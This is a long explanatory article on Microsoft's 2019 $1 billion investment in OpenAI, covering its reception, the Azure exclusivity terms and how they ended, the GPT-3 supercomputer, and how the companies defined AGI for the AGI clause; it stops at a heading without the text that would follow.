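# Microsoft's 2019 Investment of $1 Billion in OpenAI and the Promise of AGI for Everyone

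## What Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2019, and how it was received

On 22 July 2019 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco with about 100 employees. The companies said the money would support a joint attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most fields of work. OpenAI would train and run its systems on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. Both companies said that everyone should benefit if the attempt succeeded. OpenAI had started less than four years earlier as a charity, and its founders had wanted to prevent any one corporation from controlling AGI, so its choice of partner drew attention from the first day.

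### OpenAI before the deal

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015. Its founders included Elon Musk of Tesla, the engineer Greg Brockman, the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator. In its founding post, OpenAI (2015) called itself a nonprofit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders said they would encourage researchers to publish, share any patents with the world and "freely collaborate" with other institutions. They also expected to work with companies to deploy new technology. Donors had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI planned to spend only a tiny fraction in the first few years. One of the donors was Amazon Web Services, the main competitor to Microsoft's Azure.

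In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a one-page statement of principles that defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity, and promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". In its most unusual commitment, OpenAI said it would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI also expected to need "substantial resources" and to publish less because of safety and security concerns, both departures from its position in 2015.

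Most of those resources were computers. A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all recent AI, has many adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, engineers run examples through it, measure how far the output falls short, adjust the parameters slightly to improve the result, and repeat this a huge number of times. The computation required grows with the number of parameters and the amount of data, and OpenAI's researchers thought the way to make progress was to increase both.

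OpenAI's system for playing the team video game Dota 2 used networks of 159 million parameters and went through the equivalent of 45,000 years of play in ten months, according to Kahn (2020), in *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I*. The New York Times reported on 22 July 2019 that OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on this work, renting tens of thousands of chips from cloud services run by companies such as Google and Amazon (the report also ran in India, in The Sunday Guardian, as *With $1 billion from Microsoft*). Many corporate laboratories, including Google's, sat inside companies with large cloud businesses and did not pay market rates for server time, according to Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*. OpenAI's other large cost was salaries. It paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016.

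On 11 March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money but would limit their returns. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, and everything above that would go to the original nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) said that it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years and that no existing structure let it raise such sums while keeping its mission first.

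If one of these investors put in $10 million, their return would be capped at $1 billion. If the stake earned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $500 million. If it earned $800 million, the investor would keep all of it. The nonprofit would therefore receive nothing from the cap unless the company succeeded on a scale that few startups reach. OpenAI responded that AGI, if it came, would be worth orders of magnitude more than the company owed its investors. It also expected to set lower multiples for later investors.

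The nonprofit's board kept control of the new company. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in it, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed documents accepting that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake, and a large purple box in the documents warned them of this. In March, OpenAI said that it was working exclusively on "new AI technologies, not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI, but it revised that plan four months later.

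### Two announcements of one deal

Brockman wrote OpenAI's announcement, *Microsoft invests in and partners with OpenAI to support us building beneficial AGI*. OpenAI (2019) promised AGI "with widely distributed economic benefits" and a hardware and software platform within Azure "which will scale to AGI". Microsoft (2019) titled its announcement *OpenAI forms exclusive computing partnership with Microsoft to build new Azure AI supercomputing technologies* and put AGI in the subtitle. It told developers that the resulting improvements to Azure would help them build the next generation of AI applications.

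The two texts express nearly the same hopes, at times word for word. Both companies wanted AGI to work with people on problems that cross disciplines, and both named climate change, healthcare and education. Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, said in the press release that AGI would be "the most important technological development in human history", and that it was crucial to deploy it safely and distribute its economic benefits widely. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the ambition was to "democratize AI — while always keeping AI safety front and center".

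These two statements promise slightly different things. Altman spoke of distributing economic gains, and Brockman went further, writing that AGI should give everyone the "economic freedom" to pursue what they find most fulfilling. Nadella tied benefit for everyone to combining OpenAI's technology with Azure, which most naturally means that more people and firms will be able to use AI, presumably as customers. A company can greatly widen access to a product without sharing any of the profit. Neither company explained in its announcement how the gains would reach people who owned no part of either company, or mentioned the profit cap, the only mechanism OpenAI had built for that purpose. On safety, they referred to shared principles of ethics and trust but named no test, outside reviewer or decision procedure.

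The announcements did set out four practical terms:

- Microsoft would invest $1 billion, as part of a partnership lasting several years.
- Microsoft would become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, the only company from which OpenAI could obtain cloud computing, and OpenAI would move its existing services to Azure.
- The two companies would jointly develop new supercomputing technology in Azure.
- Microsoft would become OpenAI's "preferred partner" for bringing its technology to market.

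The two texts describe the licensing differently. Brockman limited it to "some of our pre-AGI technologies", while Microsoft wrote only of "new AI technologies". Brockman wrote that building a product was the most obvious way to pay for computing, but that it would change the lab's focus, whereas licensing would bring in money without doing so. This revised the March plan, as OpenAI would now look for commercial income well before AGI.

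The companies kept much of the contract private. They gave no schedule for paying the $1 billion and did not say what limit applied to Microsoft's profits. When Kahn asked about the limit, OpenAI declined to tell him, saying only that Microsoft was not among the first-round investors with the 100-fold cap. Brockman told Kahn by email that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake in the capped-profit company and had the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board, a right it had not yet used. Neither fact appears in the announcements, though both are directly relevant to who would control OpenAI.

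The companies did not at first say how much of the investment was cash and how much was Azure credit. Some observers guessed that it was largely credit. Brockman replied on the technology forum Hacker News that it was a "cash investment", according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft teams up with OpenAI in new $1B artificial intelligence partnership* (2019). Altman told the New York Times that most of the money would go on computing power. The two answers are compatible, since OpenAI could spend the cash on computing. Microsoft was its only permitted cloud supplier, so any cash it spent on cloud computing would return to Microsoft as Azure revenue. In a podcast interview quoted by Fortune (2024), Nadella later described Microsoft's investment as "not just dollars" but also computing. By then Microsoft had put in far more than the first billion, so his remark does not show that Brockman was wrong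 about 2019.

### The reception, from July 2019 to early 2020

Some newspapers repeated the companies' promises largely unchanged. In The Independent, Cuthbertson (2019), *Elon Musk's AI project to replicate the human brain receives $1 billion*, quoted Altman and Brockman at length and cited no critic of the deal. The headline credited the lab to Musk, although he had left its board in February 2018. The business press considered the deal a sensible investment. Dunn and Murray (2019), in the Fortune newsletter *Microsoft Invests In Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote that Microsoft had gained immediate business for Azure, an advantage in applying OpenAI's work, and a say in the rules for AGI.

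Other people were troubled by that say in the rules. In *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI*, Bass (2019) wrote that some in the field had seen OpenAI as a counterweight to the corporations that were hiring away talent and pulling ahead with their computing power and data. Bass called the deal "an about-face of sorts". An exclusive contract was also hard to reconcile with the founding promise to collaborate freely, although the exclusivity covered where OpenAI bought its cloud computing, and nothing the companies disclosed restricted whom it could do research with.

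Two days after the announcement, Kahn asked in Fortune how a lab founded to keep powerful AI out of corporate hands had ended up with one of the world's most valuable companies. He attributed this largely to money, saying that OpenAI could not compete with corporate laboratories while relying on donations, so it had joined them. Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told him that anyone who had believed in Musk and Altman's charitable purpose had been fooling themselves, and called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project".

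Brockman saw no contradiction. "OpenAI has the option but not the obligation to license any given technology," he told Kahn. He said licensing existed to pay for the work on AGI, and OpenAI would refuse any licence that ran against the mission. This answers the charge that Microsoft could simply take whatever the lab produced, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about dependence. By Brockman's own account, OpenAI needed the income from licences to pay for computing, and it had just agreed to get its cloud computing from Microsoft, the company most likely to want those licences. OpenAI would therefore find it much harder to refuse most licences than to refuse one on principle.

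Other critics doubted that there would be any AGI to share. The Verge's report called the lab's promises to backers "outrageous" and quoted Altman's remark that AGI could "maybe capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". MIT Technology Review noted that AGI might never be achieved. In the New York Times report, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, said that "we are no closer to AGI than we have ever been". Geoffrey Hinton, a Google researcher and one of the founders of the field, thought the problem was too big and preferred to work on things he could see how to solve. Nadella compared AGI to quantum computing and called both "high-ambition North Stars", which suggests that Microsoft did not need AGI for the investment to pay off.

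When Kahn returned to the subject at greater length in January 2020, the criticism had shifted to OpenAI's method. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur, told Kahn there was no evidence that larger networks would suddenly show common sense or conceptual thinking, and that expecting this meant ascribing "the quality of magic" to the networks. Recht asked whether the lab had heard of the law of diminishing returns. These criticisms have proved poor forecasts, because larger models trained on more data took OpenAI from GPT-2, its February 2019 text generator, to ChatGPT in under four years.

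Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University criticized OpenAI's publicity, saying that the lab did research much like everyone else's and used "aggressive press manipulation" to raise money. Ashley Pilipiszyn, a spokesperson for OpenAI, denied this and asked people to judge the lab by the impact of its work. Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, who believed in AGI but thought it was very far away, suspected that companies such as Microsoft cared mostly about better tools for narrow tasks. One term of the deal is consistent with his suspicion, because the nonprofit would keep ownership of any AGI and Microsoft could count only on technology that fell short of it.

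OpenAI also had defenders among researchers, though the fullest defence predates the Microsoft deal. The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan wrote it on 12 March 2019, the day after the capped-profit announcement, and published it more than a year later. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020) argued that anyone who thinks AGI is plausible in the near term should accept that OpenAI needs outside capital, because without it the lab would have no influence on how the technology develops. Irpan added that if AGI did not come, investors who had known the risk would lose their money and the world would get some interesting research.

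Irpan, who put the chance of AGI by 2045 at only 10 percent, took seriously the critics' questions about what would stop OpenAI from restructuring again or raising the cap from 100 times to 1,000. He thought the two sides were talking past each other because the critics understood OpenAI's argument, but "they don't think OpenAI believes their own argument".

In February 2020, the journalist Karen Hao reported in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* that OpenAI employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half of them thought it likely within 15 years. That counts against the theory that AGI was only a story for investors. But after three days at the office and nearly three dozen interviews, Hao (2020) also found that OpenAI's private conduct did not match its publicly stated values. The Next Web covered this finding that week in *OpenAI’s flagging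 techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). In Hao's account, competition and the pressure to raise money had eroded the founding ideals of openness and collaboration. Many interviewees would speak only anonymously, so readers could do little to check individual claims.

One objection from 2019 became public only in April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, had given Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the Microsoft deal. The Charter's pledge to stop competing with a safer project and help it was at the top of the list. Altman agreed. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger, according to the passage reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI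 #16*. If Microsoft could block a merger with a safer lab, OpenAI could no longer be sure of fully keeping the pledge. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud and had a colleague confirm it. Altman says he does not remember the exchange.

Mowshowitz treats the episode as important to why Amodei left OpenAI. But in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei said it was false that he and his colleagues had left because they disliked the deal with Microsoft, although he acknowledged that people at OpenAI had argued a lot about how to do it.

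## The Azure supercomputing plan: why Microsoft wanted it, what was built and how exclusivity ended

Microsoft had supplied OpenAI with computing once before, under a 2016 deal that lost money, and by early 2018 its executives saw little reason to offer another. Their emails became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its leaders and Microsoft, which went to trial in Oakland in 2026. The executives wrote candidly and with no jury in mind. But GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, cautioned that the latest batch was a partial record selected to support Musk's claims, and his lawyers had little reason to file messages that favored Microsoft.

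### The computing deals of 2016 to 2018

On 12 December 2015, hours after OpenAI announced its founding and named Amazon Web Services (AWS) among its donors, Nadella asked his team whether anyone had invited Microsoft. "AWS seems to have sneaked in there," he wrote. OpenAI initially ran its research on Amazon's cloud, under a contract that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million. When the contract came up for renewal in 2016, Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a "$50 million compute donation" from Microsoft over three years.

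Microsoft manager Brett Tanzer later described the same deal as $10 million for $60 million of Azure services, in an email that appears in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*. OpenAI paid $0.24 an hour for each GPU, the type of chip that does most of the computation in training a neural network, against a list price of $1.15. Microsoft expected to lose $15 million over the three years, but OpenAI was on course to use up its allowance in half that time. In return, Microsoft hoped mainly for publicity. An internal slide deck from August 2016 listed "thought leadership" in AI, a "halo effect" for Azure's new GPU service and a way to reach developers and startups.

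In June 2017 Musk asked Nadella for far more: 10,000 servers with Nvidia's latest GPUs, so that OpenAI could train a system to beat the best Dota 2 players. After OpenAI won a match that August, Altman formally requested computing for the next phase, in which teams of five would play each other. He estimated it would cost about $300 million at list prices and said OpenAI could pay for only some of it.

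Jason Zander, a cloud executive at Microsoft, was willing to treat a modest loss as a marketing expense. But he calculated that this deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million more than the existing contract and called it a "non-starter". Altman then proposed a partnership with Xbox, offering to share OpenAI's technology in exchange for support. The Xbox team liked the idea but would not cover the $35 million to $50 million in Azure credits that OpenAI wanted. OpenAI took the Dota 2 project to Google.

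In January 2018 Nadella asked his executives what Microsoft was getting from the relationship. He could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it might help Microsoft, according to *Nadella to testify on role in OpenAI’s founding* (AFP, TechCentral.ie, 2026). He relayed Musk's belief that OpenAI was close to major AGI breakthroughs. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical", and Harry Shum, who led its AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no sign of a breakthrough. Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning a supplier it could swap for any other.

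They still worried about letting OpenAI go. Scott thought it might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure on the way. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would also share some big innovation with Amazon. Both fears were about competition between cloud companies and didn't depend on a belief in AGI.

OpenAI left Azure for Google. In March 2018, when OpenAI was pitching plans for a commercial arm, Scott wrote to colleagues that he wondered whether its large donors knew about them. He testified that he had been asking whether OpenAI was entitled to pursue such plans, and that he had feared the talks would be "a big distraction", according to GeekWire. The donor he had in mind was Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a member of Microsoft's board. Later that year, over dinner with Altman, Scott learned that Hoffman was investing in the new for-profit company. That removed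 one of Scott's doubts, but Microsoft had not yet decided to invest.

### Why Microsoft changed its mind

Microsoft wanted the supercomputing plan mainly because of competition from Google, according to *Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email exchange of 12 June (Nadella and Scott, 2019). Scott wrote to Nadella and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates that he had been wrong to dismiss OpenAI and Google's AI laboratories while they competed at games. The laboratories had since used the infrastructure they built for games to train language models, and Microsoft could not easily copy the results.

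Scott's example was BERT, a language model from Google. Microsoft had the design of the larger version, with 340 million parameters, but its infrastructure was so inadequate that training a copy took about six months. Google had already had BERT for at least six months before Microsoft started, so it had a year to put the model into products and begin work on larger ones. Scott could see the effects in Google's search results, where one measure of question answering had jumped by 10 percentage points, and in Gmail's sentence autocomplete. He concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale". Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, the same day, saying that it explained why he wanted the deal.

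This email is better evidence than most of the documents in the Musk case, because it first came out in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Confino (2024) reported on it in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, two years before the Musk trial. But two of its four pages are blacked out entirely, and Scott was trying to persuade Gates, who wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. Scott may also have overstated the gap. By early 2020 Microsoft had released Turing, a language model with 17 billion parameters, which was 50 times the size of the BERT model that Microsoft had struggled so much with and the largest then available to the public.

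Also in June, Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve the $1 billion. In their confidential memo, Scott wrote that Google's private training infrastructure had put it ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. He argued that building a programme without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky" because Microsoft lacked experience and talent. Azure also needed a "frontier AI workload", he wrote, meaning a customer with computing jobs large enough for Microsoft to learn what it had to build.

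Such a customer would be useful because of how engineers train large models. They divide a model's layers among many machines because it is too big for one. They also run several copies of the model at once on different batches of training data, and the copies must repeatedly combine their results. Thousands of chips can then sit idle while they wait for the network. A cloud company whose customers each rent a few GPUs rarely meets this problem, so it gets little guidance on which networks, chips and software to develop. Google met it constantly because its own researchers were training models at this scale. Microsoft's deep-learning teams were too small to create the same demand, but OpenAI could.

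The cost that had put Zander off in 2017 was now part of the attraction. In January 2018 Nadella had complained that Microsoft was just renting out discounted hardware, with "no real learning/feedback cycle" back to its own work. Under the 2019 deal the two companies would design the machines together, and Microsoft would apply the lessons across Azure. Exclusivity also dealt with Zander's fear, since OpenAI could not take its next large job to Amazon. OpenAI had also begun working on language models, which mattered directly to Microsoft's search engine and office software. Nadella said in a deposition that he and Scott made the decision because they found this line of research more promising than the alternatives.

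In July 2019, Microsoft did not tell the public about its trouble with BERT or how far behind Google its chief technology officer thought it was. But its private reasons were mostly consistent with its public ones. Microsoft put the computing partnership in the headline of its announcement and told developers that a better Azure would help them, which is the memo's argument with Google left out. Scott made the same argument publicly in May 2020, when he compared OpenAI's supercomputer to a Formula 1 car, whose technology eventually reaches ordinary cars, and said it was "making all of Azure better".

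The language about AGI is harder to match with the private record. In the released parts of his email, Scott wrote about search, Gmail and training infrastructure, and did not mention AGI. The missing pages might change this picture, but the reasons he gave were enough to justify the investment even if AGI never came. Microsoft's promise to "democratize" AI is also weak evidence of its motives, because the two companies had used almost the same phrase in November 2016, when they announced the discount deal that Microsoft privately valued for its publicity.

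### The machine that Microsoft built

The companies had their first joint supercomputer within six months of the deal, according to GeekWire's trial report. Microsoft announced it in May 2020 and said it was built "in collaboration with and exclusively for OpenAI". It was a single system with more than 285,000 processor cores, 10,000 GPUs and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server. Microsoft's own comparison with the TOP500, a public ranking, placed it among the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers. Other Azure customers could rent the same types of chips and networks in smaller amounts.

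That month OpenAI also published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as the BERT model that Microsoft had struggled to copy. The paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), says that OpenAI trained all versions of GPT-3 on Nvidia V100 GPUs, on "part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft". It does not name the machine, but GeekWire's account of the trial identifies it as the joint supercomputer.

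The paper also helps explain why OpenAI needed such a machine. It measures computation in petaflop/s-days, each a day's work for a computer performing a million billion operations per second. A version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters took roughly 50 of these to train. All versions trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. With 65 times as many parameters, the full model needed more than 3,000 petaflop/s-days, or about nine years on a computer of that speed.

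The results supported Nadella and Scott's choice over the one Gates preferred. Given a few worked examples, the 2.7-billion-parameter version predicted the last word of a passage better than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing model. This is a single test, reported by OpenAI, but it suggests that Microsoft was buying research skill as well as demand for its chips.

Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing from its own AI researchers. He called the decision to invest a "one-way door". According to GeekWire's report of that day in court, he said Microsoft was handing much of its core development to another company and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". As the head of a company on trial, Nadella had an interest in stressing the risk, but he had expressed the same worry in an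 internal email in April 2022. He wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had given the young Microsoft its opening in the personal computer business and later lost its lead there.

Microsoft's spending also grew beyond the original $1 billion. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on corporate deals, testified that the company's total spending related to OpenAI would reach "upwards of $100 billion" by June 2026. That total included data centres, the cost of running OpenAI's systems and $13 billion of investment commitments.

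### How exclusivity ended

OpenAI depended on Microsoft just as heavily, which became a problem when ChatGPT succeeded. Early in 2023 Altman told Nadella that OpenAI was "just so out of capacity". ChatGPT had reached its limit of 6 million daily users, and OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. The 2019 terms prevented OpenAI from seeking a second supplier, though one might not have found enough chips at such short notice either.

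The companies loosened these terms in stages. In January 2025, Microsoft relaxed its control over where OpenAI could obtain computing, and it gave up that control in October. In April 2026, it also gave up control over where customers could obtain OpenAI's models.

In January 2025, as OpenAI announced the Stargate data-centre project with partners including SoftBank and Oracle, Microsoft replaced its exclusivity on new computing capacity with a right of first refusal. OpenAI had to offer new work to Microsoft first but could go elsewhere if Microsoft declined. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build more capacity of its own, mainly for research and training. In return, OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure. OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models, stayed exclusive to Azure.

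On 28 October 2025 Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal on future work. In return, OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services (OpenAI, 2025). Meeting that commitment depends on OpenAI's continued growth, since its revenue for 2025 was a little over $20 billion. The API remained on Azure, except for US national security customers, but OpenAI could now offer its other products on any cloud.

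Six days later OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services, the supplier it had left in 2016. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote early in 2026 that the company had relied on a single provider three years earlier and that having several now gave it "resilience and, critically, compute certainty".

Amazon then became an investor too. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment on 27 February, of which Amazon would provide $50 billion, and a strategic partnership with Amazon. The same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their own terms had not changed. Azure was still the only cloud for "stateless" API requests, which a model answers without keeping any record of earlier ones, including requests that came through OpenAI's work with Amazon. The wording seemed to leave Amazon room to run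 services that do keep a record of earlier steps, such as AI agents that carry out long tasks.

Microsoft said publicly that it was excited to see what OpenAI and Amazon would build. Relations may have been worse in private, since Windows Central mentions a 2026 report that Microsoft was considering suing OpenAI.

The companies dropped the remaining restriction on 27 April 2026, as the Musk trial began. The amended agreement, which Microsoft published, lets OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner", and new products appear on Azure first unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. Amazon quickly moved to offer OpenAI's models to its own customers. Google Cloud followed in October, making the models available on all three of the largest American clouds, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All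 Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026). Ending exclusivity did more than exclusivity had to "democratize" the models, in Nadella's sense of widening access.

### Where OpenAI gets its computing now

By late 2026 OpenAI was buying from several kinds of supplier. In August it leased a 10-gigawatt data-centre campus from a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). In November Oracle said it had secured all the funding it needed for its current round of investment, including the infrastructure it is building for OpenAI, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026) reports that TensorWave, a smaller cloud company, agreed the same month to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity over six years. TensorWave's machines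 use chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, so the deal also reduces OpenAI's dependence on one chipmaker.

By a rough estimate, the 2020 supercomputer used far less power. A V100 chip draws about 300 watts, so if that machine's 10,000 GPUs were V100s, they used about 3 megawatts in total. The TensorWave contract alone covers about 150 times as much power, and the campus lease covers more than 3,000 times as much. These ratios are somewhat too high, because data-centre figures usually include cooling and other equipment, and a lease does not mean the machines are already running.

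Microsoft remains a very large supplier to OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, though some of that may be revenue-share payments rather than charges for computing.

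## The licence for technology short of AGI: how the AGI clause worked and why it was dropped

OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, in addition to paying for computing. Until April 2026, the revenue-share payments would have ended early if OpenAI built AGI. Microsoft would also have lost some of its rights to OpenAI's technology. These terms became known as the AGI clause, and they grew out of the 2019 plan to fund research by licensing technology instead of selling products.

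### Why OpenAI kept AGI out of the licence

By July 2019 OpenAI had decided against building a product to pay for its computing, because that "would mean changing our focus". A company with a product has to find and support customers, and its researchers may end up working on whatever those customers want. OpenAI would instead license some of its pre-AGI technology to Microsoft, which would sell products based on it and handle the customers. OpenAI would spend the income on building its next system.

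The worry about focus predated the deal. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left for Tesla, wrote to Musk that building a product from scratch would "steal focus" from research and take a long time. He also thought investors might push the lab in the wrong directions. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* describes his email, which is one of the trial exhibits.

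A licence to everything OpenAI built would eventually have given Microsoft AGI, so the companies excluded AGI from the licence. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's website, which said that an AGI system "is excluded from IP licenses" and other commercial terms with Microsoft. The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI.

The AGI clause was meant to keep a potentially world-changing technology from ending up solely with one profit-driven company, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* describes the aim as preventing Microsoft from misusing AGI, citing a New York Times report based on anonymous sources at OpenAI.

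Accounts of the clause differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, writes that AGI would have made Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology "null and void". OpenAI's wording excluded only the AGI system from Microsoft's licence. On that reading, Microsoft would have kept GPT-3 and every other earlier model but lost access to the most valuable one.

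The protection also depended on the board's willingness to use it. Declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from sharing its best technology, but it would have angered Microsoft, which supplied its computers and much of its money. The directors therefore had financial reasons to declare AGI either too early or too late. The technology writer M.G. Siegler later called the arrangement "a huge conflict of interest".

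### How OpenAI came to sell products

OpenAI held off on selling a product for 11 months after Microsoft's investment. In June 2020 it released the GPT-3 API, which it called its "first commercial product" (OpenAI, 2020). By September, the API had tens of thousands of applicants.

On 22 September 2020 the companies announced the first major licence under the 2019 plan. Microsoft (2020) said it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. OpenAI left out the word "exclusively" in its own announcement and stressed that other customers could still use the model through the API. Altman explained the difference to Musk in a text message the next month, writing that OpenAI had given Microsoft "a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products" but was still free to release its work itself.

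Critics were not reassured. *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020) said in its subheading that a lab meant to benefit humanity was now "simply benefiting one of the richest companies in the world". Musk tweeted that the licence seemed "the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". In his text message to Musk, Altman also wrote that OpenAI could not compete with Google's DeepMind without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft seemed the best way to get them "with the least compromise". Musk answered that OpenAI should at least change its name.

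Microsoft took the criticism seriously in private. At a meeting in October 2020, its executives discussed the perception that Microsoft was "effectively owning" OpenAI, and Nadella said they needed to think about Musk's view, according to notes cited in a court order and reported by GeekWire. "Captured" was too strong a word for the GPT-3 licence, since OpenAI kept the model and continued to sell access to it, but it better described OpenAI's need for money. In February 2021, while negotiating Microsoft's next investment, Altman wrote to its executives that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

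Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the goal people cited most in 2022 was $100 million of revenue. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach it to keep Microsoft's investments coming. According to her notes, he told employees that Nadella and Scott had set this condition for the next round, worth up to $10 billion. Her account of Microsoft's condition comes through Altman, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI's leaders motivated staff than of Microsoft's exact terms. Karpathy had predicted this kind of pressure, and OpenAI expanded its sales staff in response to it.

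OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within two months it had 100 million users. In mid-January Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging, and told him that "sooner is best". Altman had already planned to start by the end of the month because OpenAI was short of computing capacity, although GeekWire describes the exchange as Microsoft pushing OpenAI to make money from ChatGPT. The paid version, ChatGPT Plus, launched on 1 February 2023 at $20 a month. The companies had planned in 2019 for OpenAI to do research and Microsoft to do the selling, but The Decoder reports that by March 2023 they were competing for the same business customers.

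### What the companies meant by AGI

The AGI clause needed a definition of AGI, and the companies used several. In the 2019 announcement, Brockman described AGI as a system that could reach "world-expert level" in more fields of study than any single person. The contract, which became public as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, instead defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. This is almost word for word the Charter's definition.

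Unlike Brockman's description, which is about expertise, the contract's is about work. A system that could answer any expert's questions but needed a person to direct each step might meet Brockman's description. It would fail the contract's test because it was not autonomous.

When Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a financial test called "Sufficient AGI". The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI would meet the test once it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion, of which Microsoft's share was $92 billion at the time. OpenAI's board would decide whether its AI could earn that much, but Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation.

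Some news reports described this as a requirement to have made $100 billion. The wording that Willison quotes requires only the ability to make it, and The Decoder confirms that OpenAI did not need to earn it first. The difference matters because a board can find that a system has this ability long before the company earns the profits.

Whether the strongest AI systems of late 2026 count as AGI depends on which of these tests is used. The systems can work at a very high level in mathematics, programming and several other fields, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. There is a good case that they meet Brockman's description, because hardly any person is a world expert in more than one or two fields. The case is weaker if mastering a field includes choosing which problems are worth solving.

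A model that runs on a computer probably does not meet the contract's 2019 definition of AGI, because much paid work, such as nursing, building and cooking, is physical and the model cannot do it alone. The model would come much closer if the board counted only work done at a computer. The published definition does not specify which work to count, or whether to measure it by hours, wages or tasks.

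The profit test depends on a forecast. In late 2024 OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, but its existing systems would pass if the board projected that they could earn $20 billion a year in profit for five years. Because profit depends on the market as much as on a system's abilities, a popular but narrow product could also pass. A general system could fail if competitors sold equally good ones at low prices.

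Nadella proposed a much harder test, saying that the real sign of AGI would be growth of 10 percent a year in the world economy. No system of late 2026 comes close to meeting that standard. As far as anyone has reported, the test was never part of the contract.

### How the clause lost its force

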